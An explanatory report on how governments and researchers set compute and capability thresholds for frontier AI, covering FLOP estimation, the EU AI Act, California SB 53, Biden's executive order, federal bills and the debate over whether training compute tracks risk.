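# How governments and researchers set compute and capability thresholds for AI

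## What are compute and capability thresholds?

In AI governance, a threshold is a line, fixed in advance, beyond which a model or the company that made it comes under extra duties. Legislators in the European Union and California set compute thresholds, which are based on the amount of arithmetic used to train a model. AI companies, in their own safety policies, mostly set capability thresholds, which are based on what a model can do, such as give real help to someone trying to make a biological weapon. Both kinds serve much the same purpose, which is to help decide which models to examine closely. Developers release a great many models, few of them could plausibly help cause a disaster, and nobody has time to examine them all.

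The thresholds concern frontier models, which are general-purpose models among the most capable of their time. The companies that train them are called frontier developers. Because the most capable models change over time, some laws use a number to define the term. California's SB 53, available in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as a broadly trained, general-purpose model that took more than 10^26 operations to train.

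### Counting the arithmetic

Those operations are the unit of training compute, the total number of arithmetic steps a developer's computers perform in training a model. One step on numbers with a fractional part is a floating-point operation, or FLOP. This unit is often confused with FLOP per second, which chip makers use to measure the speed of their chips. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, likens compute to the distance a car has travelled, which makes a chip's speed the speed of the car. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) calculates that an Nvidia A100 running at its full speed of 312 trillion FLOP per second for a week performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP. At that rate, it would need roughly a thousand years to reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, which is why developers use thousands of chips at once.

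Nobody has to count the steps one by one. A language model is a large collection of adjustable numbers, its parameters, and it learns from text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For every token, training involves a forward pass, in which the model predicts what comes next, and a backward pass, which determines how each parameter should change. The forward pass takes about two operations per parameter (a multiplication and an addition) and the backward pass about four. Hence the rule of thumb:

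training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Meta's largest Llama 3 model is a good worked example because *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Llama Team, 2024) gives both inputs, 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion tokens.

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

Meta reports the same figure. It is nearly four times the EU's threshold of 10^25 and a bit over a third of California's 10^26, so a model of this size falls under the EU's rules but not California's. To reach California's threshold with the same number of parameters, Meta would have needed to train on about 41 trillion tokens.

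The European Commission (2025) gives this formula in its guidelines for developers, but only for "dense" models, which use every parameter for every token. Many newer models are mixtures of experts, in which only some of the parameters are active for any one token. For these, *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, counts only the active parameters. A model with a trillion parameters, of which 50 billion are active, would be treated as a model with 50 billion.

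A developer can also estimate compute from the hardware, multiplying the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the fraction of that peak they achieved. In one of the Commission's examples, an image generator took 200,000 chip-hours at a peak of 300 trillion FLOP per second and an assumed 50% utilisation, which gives about 10^23 FLOP. The Commission accepts either method as long as the developer believes the estimate is accurate to within 30%. An error of that size wouldn't affect whether the big Llama model is over the threshold, but it could for a model estimated at 9 × 10^24 FLOP.

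The formula is normally applied to pre-training, the long main run, but developers then improve the model with fine-tuning (further training on selected examples) and reinforcement learning (training by reward). SB 53 counts both of these later stages. The EU total also includes the compute used to generate private synthetic training data, including discarded samples. It excludes failed experiments, safety tests, and the compute that went into a larger "parent" model whose outputs a developer uses to train a smaller one. Heim and Koessler argued in 2024 for counting only pre-training, partly because fine-tuning usually added only about 1%, but long reinforcement-learning runs have since become routine. Neither law counts inference compute, which a finished model uses when people run it.

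Training compute appeals to legislators mainly because developers can calculate it before training begins. A developer chooses the number of parameters and tokens before renting the chips, so it can tell months ahead whether a planned model will cross the threshold, whereas nobody can test the capabilities of a model that does not exist yet. Compute also rises with spending. Heim and Koessler estimate that, at 2024 prices, renting chips for a final training run costs about $7 million for 10^25 operations and about $70 million for 10^26, which is enough to leave most universities and start-ups outside the rules.

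### From compute to capability to risk

Computation is harmless in itself, so a compute threshold makes sense only as a proxy for risk. Heim and Koessler describe three relationships that connect compute to risk. More compute tends to lower a model's loss, a measure of its prediction error. Lower loss tends to go with greater capabilities, and greater capabilities with greater risk. Each relationship is imprecise, and the one between compute and capabilities also changes over time as better methods raise algorithmic efficiency, the capability that a given amount of training compute produces.

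A capability threshold is a stated level of a capability of concern at which safeguards or duties begin. A capability of concern is something a model can do that could help cause severe harm. *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of frontier developers, gives the example of a system that can provide clear instructions for making a highly lethal and transmissible pathogen. Each threshold applies to a domain, which is an area of harm with its own experts and tests, such as biology, cyberattack or automated AI research.

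Finding out whether a model has crossed a capability threshold requires an evaluation, a test of what the model can do or tends to do. This can be as simple as a set of exam questions. But a model that recites textbook virology adds little danger if the textbook is widely available, so evaluators often want to measure uplift, which is how much better people do at a harmful task with the model than with the other tools they have. The result depends on what those other tools are. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that developers use differing baselines. Two companies could therefore both report "little uplift" and mean quite different things.

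A risk threshold is a stated level of expected harm, defined by likelihood and severity, that people treat as unacceptable. A number of FLOP or a score on a virology test doesn't by itself specify how much harm is too much. Older industries already have risk thresholds. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) cites American aviation, where a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public above one in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable, and a risk below one in a million is "broadly acceptable".

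SB 53 specifies the severity part of such a threshold but leaves the likelihood vague. Its definition of catastrophic risk requires a single incident of certain kinds, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon, that kills or seriously injures over 50 people or does damage worth over $1 billion. The definition describes likelihood only as "foreseeable and material", which could cover almost any probability from one in ten to one in a million.

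Regulating AI directly by risk is difficult, mostly because nobody can estimate the risk well. Aircraft engineers have decades of failures to learn from, but there is no comparable record of AI-assisted catastrophes. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend using risk to set capability thresholds. They suggest first deciding how much risk is acceptable, then building a risk model, which traces the path from a capability to the harm. The capability threshold is the level of capability at which the estimated risk would pass the acceptable limit unless the developer added safeguards. Evaluators then test for that level instead of trying to measure risk each time.

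Some invented numbers show the appeal and the difficulty of deriving a capability threshold from a risk threshold. Suppose a government will accept an added risk of at most 1 in 10,000 per year of a mass-casualty biological attack, and suppose 20 groups a year would attempt one with a model's help. To stay within that limit, the model must raise each group's chance of success by no more than about 1 in 200,000. No experiment with human volunteers could detect an effect that small. Evaluators have to test for something easier to measure, such as whether novices can complete a difficult laboratory step, and experts have to judge how the results relate to a real attack. If only two groups a year would try, the acceptable increase is ten times larger, but no test of the model can show how many groups would try. This is presumably why Koessler and colleagues want risk thresholds to inform capability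 thresholds but not determine them mechanically.

In practice the pieces work in sequence. For a developer planning a run the size of the big Llama model in the EU today, it goes roughly like this:

1. The developer multiplies out the planned parameters and tokens and sees that the model will exceed 10^25 FLOP. It must notify the Commission within two weeks at the latest.
2. The developer evaluates the model, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to draw out harmful behaviour.
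3. The results bear on which safeguards the model needs. A model with weak biological abilities and strong hacking abilities calls for different protections from one with the reverse.

Crossing a compute threshold prompts an evaluation of the model, and the results mostly determine which safeguards it needs. Some duties depend on compute alone, including notification and basic cybersecurity. Heim and Koessler accept this as long as developers can drop precautions that turn out to be unnecessary, but they object to using compute alone to decide which safeguards a model ultimately needs.

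In California, the sequence includes a test of the company as well as the model. A frontier developer counts as a "large frontier developer" if its group had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Large frontier developers must publish a safety framework in which they define their own capability thresholds for catastrophic risk. A rule based only on a company's revenue or spending, regardless of how much compute any one model uses, would be an entity-based threshold.

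### Two ways to be wrong

Any threshold will miss some dangerous models and burden some harmless ones. The Frontier Model Forum warns that a compute threshold may overlook small models with harmful abilities and overwhelm evaluators with large models that have only benign ones. Lowering the threshold catches more dangerous models but makes more developers do unnecessary paperwork, and raising it does the reverse. Reducing both errors at once requires a better measure, but better measures are more expensive and arrive later, which is the reason to use a crude, inexpensive test first and a careful one second.

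Missing a dangerous model is harder to correct than flagging a harmless one. If a harmless model crosses the compute threshold, an evaluation should show that it is harmless, and only some time and money are lost, but a dangerous model below the threshold may never be evaluated. This is a reason to set the threshold fairly low when it serves as a first filter, provided that crossing it triggers only modest duties. Heim and Koessler likewise say that stricter requirements call for a higher threshold. Setting it too low, though, would take evaluators' time away from dangerous models.

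The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes a remedy in EU law for each error. A provider whose model is above the threshold can argue that it lacks the capabilities the law presumes. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel, if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models. The first remedy will probably work better, because a company has good reason to come forward if its model is harmless but little reason to if its model is small and dangerous. California's legislators recognized the same gap when they wrote in SB 53 that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation.

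Capability thresholds can also lead to underestimating or overestimating risk. Evaluators may miss an ability that a determined attacker would find. Or a model may have a dangerous ability but be unlikely to cause harm, because the people who would misuse it cannot get access to it. Koessler and colleagues thought in 2024 that companies mostly asked whether a capability could lead to disaster and neglected how likely that was, which can make a threshold stricter than it needs to be.

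### Who could set the line

Four groups are involved. The regulator is the public body with legal power over developers. In the EU this is the Commission, which since August 2026 has been able to evaluate models itself, order their recall and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. An AI safety institute, such as the UK's AI Security Institute or the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is a government body that tests advanced models and studies their risks, usually without power to regulate. The frontier developer trains the model, knows what went into it and can test it before anyone else. Independent researchers in universities, non-profits and testing firms contribute methods and specialist knowledge from fields like virology and network security.

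Setting a threshold for a particular domain requires judging how much harm is acceptable, understanding how the harm would come about and measuring the model, and no one party is well placed to do all three. Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate judges of acceptable risk, but regulators may still lack specialists such as virologists. The European Commission's evaluation unit had 36 staff just before its new powers began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). An institute can test a model but may be unable to make anyone act on the result. Outside researchers also lack that authority, and they often depend on the developer for access.

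SB 53 lets developers choose their own capability thresholds. Developers hold much of the technical expertise, as the Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026) acknowledges, but they also profit from releasing their models, and a company that sets its own threshold can be tempted to decide afterwards that the risk was acceptable. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), California's Government Operations Agency recommended in November 2026 that the state instead set the baseline standards and that companies be required to undergo independent testing throughout training, development and deployment.

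## Where do the compute numbers in today's laws come from?

Almost every compute threshold for frontier models is either 10^25 or 10^26 operations. The European Union uses 10^25, while California, New York, South Korea and the leading US federal bill use 10^26. Lawmakers published no calculation connecting either number to a level of danger. An American executive order first put 10^26 into law as a temporary measure, and drafters have reused it since, often in the same words.

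The idea of a compute threshold is a few months older than the order. According to *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, OpenAI proposed in May 2023 that oversight of superintelligence might start at a threshold of capability or of "resources like compute". That same month, Microsoft suggested that a compute threshold might be "the best option on offer today" for deciding which models to regulate.

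### Biden's executive order

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023, contains three compute numbers (Federal Register, 2023). Companies had to report on a model if they trained it with more than 10^26 operations, or with more than 10^23 if they trained it primarily on biological sequence data, such as DNA or protein sequences. Owners of computing clusters had to report any cluster with a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second, provided the machines were in one data centre and had fast enough connections. Biden told the Secretary of Commerce to define the technical conditions for reporting and keep them up to date. The three numbers applied only until the Secretary defined them.

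A company above the threshold had to tell the government what training it was doing or planning, how it protected the model's weights (its trained parameters) and how the model performed in adversarial tests. These provisions did not stop the company from training or releasing the model. Biden also wanted American cloud providers to report foreign customers who used more than 10^26 operations to train a model on a cluster of the reportable size, because such a model might help with cyberattacks. Using the same number for such different purposes suggests that nobody derived it from a particular danger.

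Biden gave no reasons in the order for any of the thresholds, but arithmetic shows how they are related. A cluster running at 10^20 operations per second would perform 10^26 operations in a million seconds, or about 12 days. Real training runs achieve perhaps 40% of the theoretical maximum, so the same work would take about a month. The cluster threshold therefore roughly describes a machine that could train a reportable model in a month. At full speed, the same cluster would reach the biological threshold in 17 minutes.

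Biden's general threshold of 10^26 operations was about five times higher than the training compute of the largest known model at the time, OpenAI's GPT-4. The research group Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 operations. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining frontier model*, cites Epoch's count of publicly disclosed models at or above 10^25 operations, in which GPT-4, from March 2023, is the earliest. The threshold makes sense if the aim was to hear about the next generation of models before companies finished training them, and to leave alone the ones already on sale.

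The dangers the drafters had in mind determined what a company had to report, but they don't explain why the duty began at 10^26. The drafters called the reportable models "dual-use foundation models", meaning models that could perform tasks posing a serious risk to security or public health. Until the government issued guidance on testing, companies had to hand over any test results they had on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, influence operations and self-replication.

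The biological threshold comes closest to a judgement about a specific danger, since setting it a thousand times lower than the general one only makes sense if smaller specialised models might do serious harm. But the 10^23 line applied before either of the two studies Biden requested in the same order existed. He commissioned the National Academies to study how AI could increase biosecurity risks, including the risks from models trained on biological data, and gave the Secretary of Homeland Security 180 days to report on which types of model might present such risks.

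Commerce began by sending a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as likely developers, according to Inside Government Contracts' *Every Quarter on the Quarter* (2024). In September 2024 the department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a permanent rule. Akin Gump's *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters* describes quarterly reports that would cover a company's plans for the next six months. Almost a year after Biden set 10^26 operations as a placeholder for general models, the bureau proposed keeping it. It also proposed keeping 10^20 operations per second for clusters, but raising the minimum connection speed for a reportable cluster from 100 to 300 gigabits per second. The bureau expected to update these conditions as the technology advanced, according to JD Supra's *BIS Proposes New Reporting Requirements for the Development of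 Advanced AI Models*.

Commerce had not finished the rule when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, and the reporting duties ended there. (A US Treasury rule on investment in Chinese AI companies also uses compute figures, but it restricts investors and places no safety duties on developers.)

### The European Union's two numbers

European legislators agreed on the AI Act in December 2023, nine months after OpenAI released GPT-4. Under Article 51(2), the law presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities", and so may pose systemic risk, if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The Act defines such capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. The legal test is therefore relative to the best models of the time, whatever they can do, and the compute number is a way of guessing which models meet it.

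A recital in the Act describes training compute as one of the relevant approximations for a model's capabilities, and calls for adjusting the initial threshold as algorithms and hardware improve. That is a reason to use compute, but not to choose 10^25 over, say, 3 × 10^25. The most likely explanation for the number is the amount of compute used to train GPT-4. A threshold of 10^25 was just below the training compute of the largest known model, while Biden's was well above it. This fits their different purposes, because the Europeans wanted to impose duties on leading models that already existed.

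Those duties are heavier than anything in Biden's order. Besides the notification, evaluation and cybersecurity duties, a provider above the threshold must assess and reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents.

Outside experts later studied the threshold for the Commission's Joint Research Centre. Their report, *Training Compute Thresholds – Key Considerations for the EU AI Act* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), listed "which models should be captured" among the matters still needing clarification. They thought science alone could not settle this, because the answer depends on what the regulation is meant to achieve. They suggested using compute to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models for scrutiny. They advised against using it to track a fixed level of capability, because improving algorithms keep lowering the compute needed to reach any given level.

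This rationale is reasonable, but it was offered after the number was set, and it is the experts' opinion, not the Commission's policy. It also fits the number poorly, because the threshold is fixed while the standard is relative to other models. Rijo reports that by June 2025 Epoch AI had counted 33 publicly disclosed models from 12 developers at or above 10^25. Some of them were by then too old to be among the most advanced.

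The EU's lower number comes from the guidelines that the Commission published in July 2025. The Act has a set of basic duties for all general-purpose models, such as technical documentation and a copyright policy, but it has no compute figure for deciding which models are general-purpose. The Commission settled on 10^23 operations, together with the ability to generate text, images or video. It did publish a reason for this one. The Act's recitals treat a billion parameters, trained on a large amount of data, as a sign of generality, and the Commission took 10^23 as the approximate compute for such a model. The rule of thumb from the previous section gives the amount of data this implies:

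10^23 ÷ (6 × 10^9) ≈ 1.7 × 10^13 tokens

That is about 17 trillion tokens, slightly more than Meta used for its largest Llama 3 model, so "a large amount of data" is, if anything, an understatement. The reasoning is easy to follow, but it concerns how general a model is, not how dangerous it is.

Under the guidelines, a company that modifies somebody else's model becomes the provider of a new model if the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original. For the big Llama model, at 3.8 × 10^25 operations, a third is about 1.3 × 10^25, which is more than most companies have ever used to train a model. If the modifier can't find out the original figure, it uses a third of the relevant threshold instead, which is about 3.3 × 10^24 for a model with systemic risk and 3.3 × 10^22 for any other general-purpose model. The Commission acknowledged that few modifications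 would currently qualify. A third is a convenient way to define a large amount of extra training, but a modest amount of fine-tuning can also change a model's behaviour considerably. One of the companion studies to Erben and colleagues' work therefore proposes classifying modified models by changes in their behaviour.

The EU's numbers do not appear to have changed in 2026. In October Rijo still gave 10^25 and 10^23 as the current figures.

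### California, New York and Illinois

State Senator Scott Wiener introduced California's SB 1047 in February 2024, a little over three months after Biden's order. The bill covered models trained with "a quantity of computing power greater than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations". Exactly the same words appear in Biden's order, in SB 53 and, apart from a misprint in the number, in the federal FRONTIER Act. This shared wording is strong evidence that the American figure comes from Biden's order.

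In the version they passed, legislators added a requirement that a model's compute cost more than $100 million. A second category included fine-tuned versions of covered models if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost at least $10 million.

Heim and Koessler (2024) estimated that a run of 10^26 operations costs about $70 million. At that price, $100 million buys about 1.4 × 10^26 operations, so the cost test was already somewhat stricter than the compute test. If the price of compute halved, a developer could train a model with nearly 2.9 × 10^26 operations without being covered. The $100 million condition would therefore have worked as a compute threshold that rose as chips became cheaper. It protected smaller companies, but a model is no safer because it was cheaper to train. For fine-tuning, the compute test was the harder one to meet, since 3 × 10^25 operations cost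 about $21 million.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. His veto message objected to regulating only the largest and most expensive models, since smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous or more so. Exactly a year later he signed SB 53, which uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations. SB 53 asks much less of developers, mainly disclosure, which makes a crude threshold easier to accept.

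SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026. According to National Law Review's *California's SB 53* (2026), every frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. It must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Large frontier developers, those with revenue above $500 million, must also review their safety frameworks every year. Penalties can reach $1 million per violation.

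California's definition of a frontier developer partly settles when modifying a model brings a company under the law, a question the Commission addressed with its one-third rule. According to the statutory text on the California Department of Technology's site, a frontier developer is someone who has used, or intends to use, enough compute on the model to reach the threshold of 10^26 operations. A company that downloads a frontier-sized model and fine-tunes it with little compute therefore doesn't become a frontier developer, even though the finished model took more than 10^26 operations in total. The Commission's rule instead depends on how large the modification is relative to the original model.

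The same department must recommend each year whether to update the definitions, with its first report due by 1 January 2027. It has to make sure that "frontier model" still applies to models at the frontier of AI development. It must also consider how early and how easily a developer can tell whether the law covers it, whether outsiders can verify the answer, what interested parties think, and what thresholds other governments use for managing catastrophic risk. These considerations are reasonable, but none of them requires the department to estimate how much compute makes a model dangerous. The state also has to align with a federal definition where that suits the law's purposes. But federal drafters have been taking their definitions from the states, so state and federal officials can cite each other for the 10^26 threshold without either having examined it.

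New York's RAISE Act, as amended in March 2026, uses the same two figures, 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue, according to Rijo. Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law, SB 315. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three state laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

### The federal bills

Congress has considered a 10^26 threshold several times without enacting it. A bill described in Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* would have had the Department of Energy test models above that threshold. According to the article, the threshold was deliberately high, to cover frontier models but not routine commercial ones. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence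 Act. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* found that the draft's definitions, including the 10^26 threshold, largely matched those in the state laws.

The two representatives followed this in July with the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925. It again defines frontier models as those trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) prints the figure as "10✖26", which literally means 260, but the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) gives it as 10^26.

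Crossing that line alone would oblige a developer to publish transparency reports and report incidents. The heavier duties depend on the size of the company, measured over the previous three years:

- A large developer has revenue above $50 million and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development. It must publish a safety framework and undergo a yearly audit.
- A very large developer has revenue above $5 billion and has spent at least $10 billion. It must also retain a licensed outside organisation to assess on a continuing basis whether it is controlling catastrophic risk adequately.

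One billion dollars would pay for about fourteen training runs of 10^26 operations at 2024 prices, so a company that spends that much on AI in three years has almost certainly crossed the compute line already. Compute would therefore rarely decide who owes the heavier duties. In Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), Representative Scott Franklin says the bill focuses on "the handful of companies" building the most powerful models and not on start-ups. This argument about who can bear the burden of regulation may well be a good one, but it would apply equally to a line at 5 × 10^25 or 3 × 10^26.

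Unlike the state laws, the July bill includes a criterion based on danger. A new Under Secretary of Commerce would have to set each threshold so that it covers only the models and developers whose activities present catastrophic risk, taking account of improvements in algorithms and hardware. But the Under Secretary could only raise the thresholds, even though meeting the criterion would sometimes require lowering them as algorithms improve. The sponsors also did not publish any finding that 10^26 meets the criterion today.

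H.R. 9925 was introduced and sent to committee on 23 July, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists no further action. Trahan has since put forward a revised version without Obernolte's name formally on it. The July bill would have barred states from imposing their own new duties on transparency, auditing and incident reporting for catastrophic risk, and its sponsors aimed that clause at the California, New York and Illinois laws. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, report that the revised bill leaves stronger state laws in place, as do two rival bills, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act. That is the revision's most important change for the numbers in this section, because a developer could face federal and state definitions at once if any of the three bills passed in its present form. None has passed. Democrats won both chambers in November, as Lau, Frame and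 colleagues (2026) describe in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, so the new Congress may well start again from different text.

### The numbers side by side

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026. It leaves the compute threshold to a decree, which sets it at 10^26 operations. Chinese legal scholars suggested a similar threshold in a draft law in March 2024, but specified only "a certain level" of compute, parameters or use.

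Of these figures, the biological threshold in Biden's order has the best claim to be based on a specific danger, but it is no longer in force. The 10^25 and 10^26 thresholds seem best explained as levels just below and somewhat above GPT-4's training compute. The table is current as of early December 2026.

| Jurisdiction | Number | What is counted | Duty triggered | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
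| US, Executive Order 14110 | 10^26, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Operations used in training | Report training plans, security and test results to the government | Revoked January 2025 |
| US, Executive Order 14110 | 10^20 per second | Theoretical maximum speed of a cluster in one data centre | Report the cluster's location and total power | Revoked January 2025 |
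| US, Commerce proposal | 10^26 for models, 10^20 per second for clusters | Training operations; cluster speed | Quarterly reports | Unfinished when the order was revoked |
| EU, AI Act | 10^25 | Cumulative training compute | Notification, evaluation, risk reduction, incident reports, cybersecurity | In force |
| EU, Commission guidelines | 10^23, plus ability to generate text, images or video | Cumulative training compute | Basic duties for general-purpose models | In use |
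| EU, Commission guidelines | More than a third of the original model's compute | Compute used for the modification | Modifier takes on a provider's duties | In use |
| California, SB 1047 | 10^26 and $100 million; for fine-tuned versions, 3 × 10^25 and $10 million | Training or fine-tuning operations and their cost | Safety protocols and audits | Vetoed September 2024 |
| California, SB 53 | 10^26; heavier duties above $500 million revenue | Original training and later modifications | Transparency and incident reports; safety framework for large developers | In force since January 2026 |
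| New York, RAISE Act | 10^26 and $500 million revenue | Training operations; company revenue | Safety framework and incident reports | Enacted; amended March 2026 |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act | 10^26 | Cumulative training compute | Risk assessment and management | In force since January 2026 |
| US, FRONTIER Act (July 2026 text) | 10^26; heavier duties by revenue and AI spending | Original training and later modifications | Transparency and incident reports; framework, audits and outside assessment for larger developers | Not enacted; sponsor has revised the text |

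## How well does training compute pick out dangerous models, and for how long?

Lawmakers seem to have chosen 10^25 and 10^26 operations with the size of GPT-4 in mind. A regulator can use those numbers to identify big models, but not to determine whether the big models are the dangerous ones. In 2024, Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defended training compute as the best first filter available. Sara Hooker, who then led a research lab at the AI company Cohere, criticized the idea of compute thresholds in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, arguing that the link between compute and risk is uncertain and keeps changing. Heim and Koessler have the stronger argument about what a threshold is for, but the evidence since 2024 mostly supports Hooker on how long any particular number stays useful.

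### The case for a first filter

Heim and Koessler name several measures that would track risk better than training compute, including capability evaluations and "effective compute", which is training compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms. But these are all much harder to measure. A first filter has to be easy to apply and work early, often before the model exists. That rules out evaluations, which need a model to test, and counting users, which a model doesn't have before release.

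An outsider can also check a compute figure. A cloud company knows how many chips it rented out and for how long, so it could confirm a developer's total without learning anything about the training data or method. The figure is hard to game too, because with a given method, shortening a run to stay below the threshold produces a weaker model, which is roughly what the regulator wanted.

The evidence that compute tracks capability comes from scaling laws, which describe a regular relationship between a model's training compute and its loss. Useful abilities track loss less regularly, but in 2024 compute still seemed to track capability among the leading models. *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, which the AI policy publication Transformer ran shortly after Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, pointed out that the leading language models had consistently been those trained with the most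 compute. GPT-4, Claude 3.5, Gemini 1.0 and Llama 3.1 were roughly equal in ability and used similar amounts of compute.

Transformer also argued that without a compute threshold, regulators who measured dangerous capabilities directly would have to require expensive evaluations of every new model, including thousands that could be expected to pose no risk, and that start-ups would suffer most. This is a strong practical argument, because anyone who wants evaluations to decide which models need safeguards still has to decide which models to evaluate.

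### Hooker's objections

In *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), a policy primer based on Hooker's essay, Cohere argues that compute is only one factor in a model's capability, and capability is only one factor in its risk. Cleaner data, fine-tuning, new architectures and access to tools also improve capability. Risk also depends on what was in the training data, where people use the model and how much safety work the developer did. Doctors can use a birth weight threshold to identify infants at risk because the relationship between birth weight and harm is direct and well evidenced, but Cohere sees no such relationship for compute.

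Some of the examples overstate how much the compute needed for a task has fallen. In 2012, Google used 16,000 processor cores to recognise cats in images, and a year later other researchers did the same task with two cores and four graphics chips. Graphics chips do far more arithmetic per second than processor cores, so the number of operations fell by less than the number of processors.

Another example is Falcon 180B, which much smaller models outperformed, including Meta's Llama 3 8B. The names give the parameters in billions, so the smaller model has about a twentieth as many. Parameters are only half of the formula for compute, though. Falcon's developers reported training on 3.5 trillion tokens and Meta on about 15 trillion, which gives:

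Falcon 180B: 6 × (1.8 × 10^11) × (3.5 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP

Llama 3 8B: 6 × (8 × 10^9) × (1.5 × 10^13) ≈ 7 × 10^23 FLOP

The better model therefore used about a fifth of the compute, not a twentieth. This is still a counterexample to the idea that more compute means more capability. But Llama 3 8B came out several months later, so part of the gap is due to progress over time. Both models are far below 10^25, so no general threshold would have treated them differently. Cohere's primer was also mistaken in suggesting that no existing model was likely to meet the current thresholds. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 passed the EU's threshold in March 2023.

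Heim and Koessler replied that Hooker had identified relevant challenges but neglected the purpose of a threshold, which is only to pick out models for closer examination. They accepted that some models below the threshold could be dangerous, and thought other laws could deal with some of them. They also expected better algorithms to weaken the link between training compute and risk gradually, giving regulators time to adjust.

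The two sides agree more than their exchange suggests. Cohere asks policymakers to consider complementary measures and thresholds that change over time, and Heim and Koessler recommend both. Their remaining disagreement is empirical and concerns how loosely training compute tracks risk and how fast that link is weakening.

OpenAI and Anthropic have released data that bear on this question. In November 2026, OpenAI published the pre-training loss of its models since GPT-3.5, and Kaplan (2026) then published Anthropic's in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan explains that this loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model learns to solve problems and write code. According to Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pre-training loss, but o3 scored 149 for capability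 and GPT-4o scored 127, largely because of reinforcement learning.

That pair fits a wider pattern. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that pre-training loss changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. He concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress over that time came from training done after pre-training and from the move to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Meanwhile, Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its capabilities index grew almost twice as fast after April 2024 as in the two years before.

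Heim and Koessler argue that compute predicts danger because more compute lowers loss, and lower loss goes with greater capability. But at OpenAI, capability rose for close to three years while loss hardly changed. Caputo (2025) had warned of this in January of that year in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, noting that frontier AI laws largely assumed that more advanced abilities would come from larger pre-training runs. The assumption hasn't failed permanently, since OpenAI's pre-training began improving again with GPT-5.3. Counting the compute used in reinforcement learning, as California and the EU do, would also restore part of the link between compute and capability, but it is hard to tell how much because companies publish little about that compute.

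All of this evidence is about loss and general ability, so it bears only indirectly on whether a model can help with a pathogen or a cyberattack.

### Gaining capability without crossing the line

Heim and Koessler's point that a smaller run produces a weaker model holds only if the developer starts from scratch and changes nothing else. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) cites Pistillo and Villalobos for four ways to get a frontier-level model while staying under a training threshold. A developer can fine-tune a smaller existing model, reuse components of existing models, add parameters to a trained model, or use unusually large amounts of inference compute. Another way is distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs.

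Training compute can be a poor guide to the capabilities of a model that has been improved after pre-training. Fine-tuning typically adds around 1% to the compute of pre-training, according to Heim and Koessler, but improvements after pre-training can be worth as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. Suppose a developer trains a model with 9 × 10^24 operations and uses another 1% to improve it. Even with fine-tuning included, the legal total is only 9.1 × 10^24, still under the EU's threshold. If the improvement is worth a fivefold increase in compute, the model performs like one trained with 4.5 × 10^25 operations, which is over that threshold. If it is worth a twentyfold increase, the equivalent is 1.8 × 10^26, which is over California's threshold too.

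Reusing someone else's model raises the same problem, and the California and EU rules on modified models don't cover a company that adds only a little compute.

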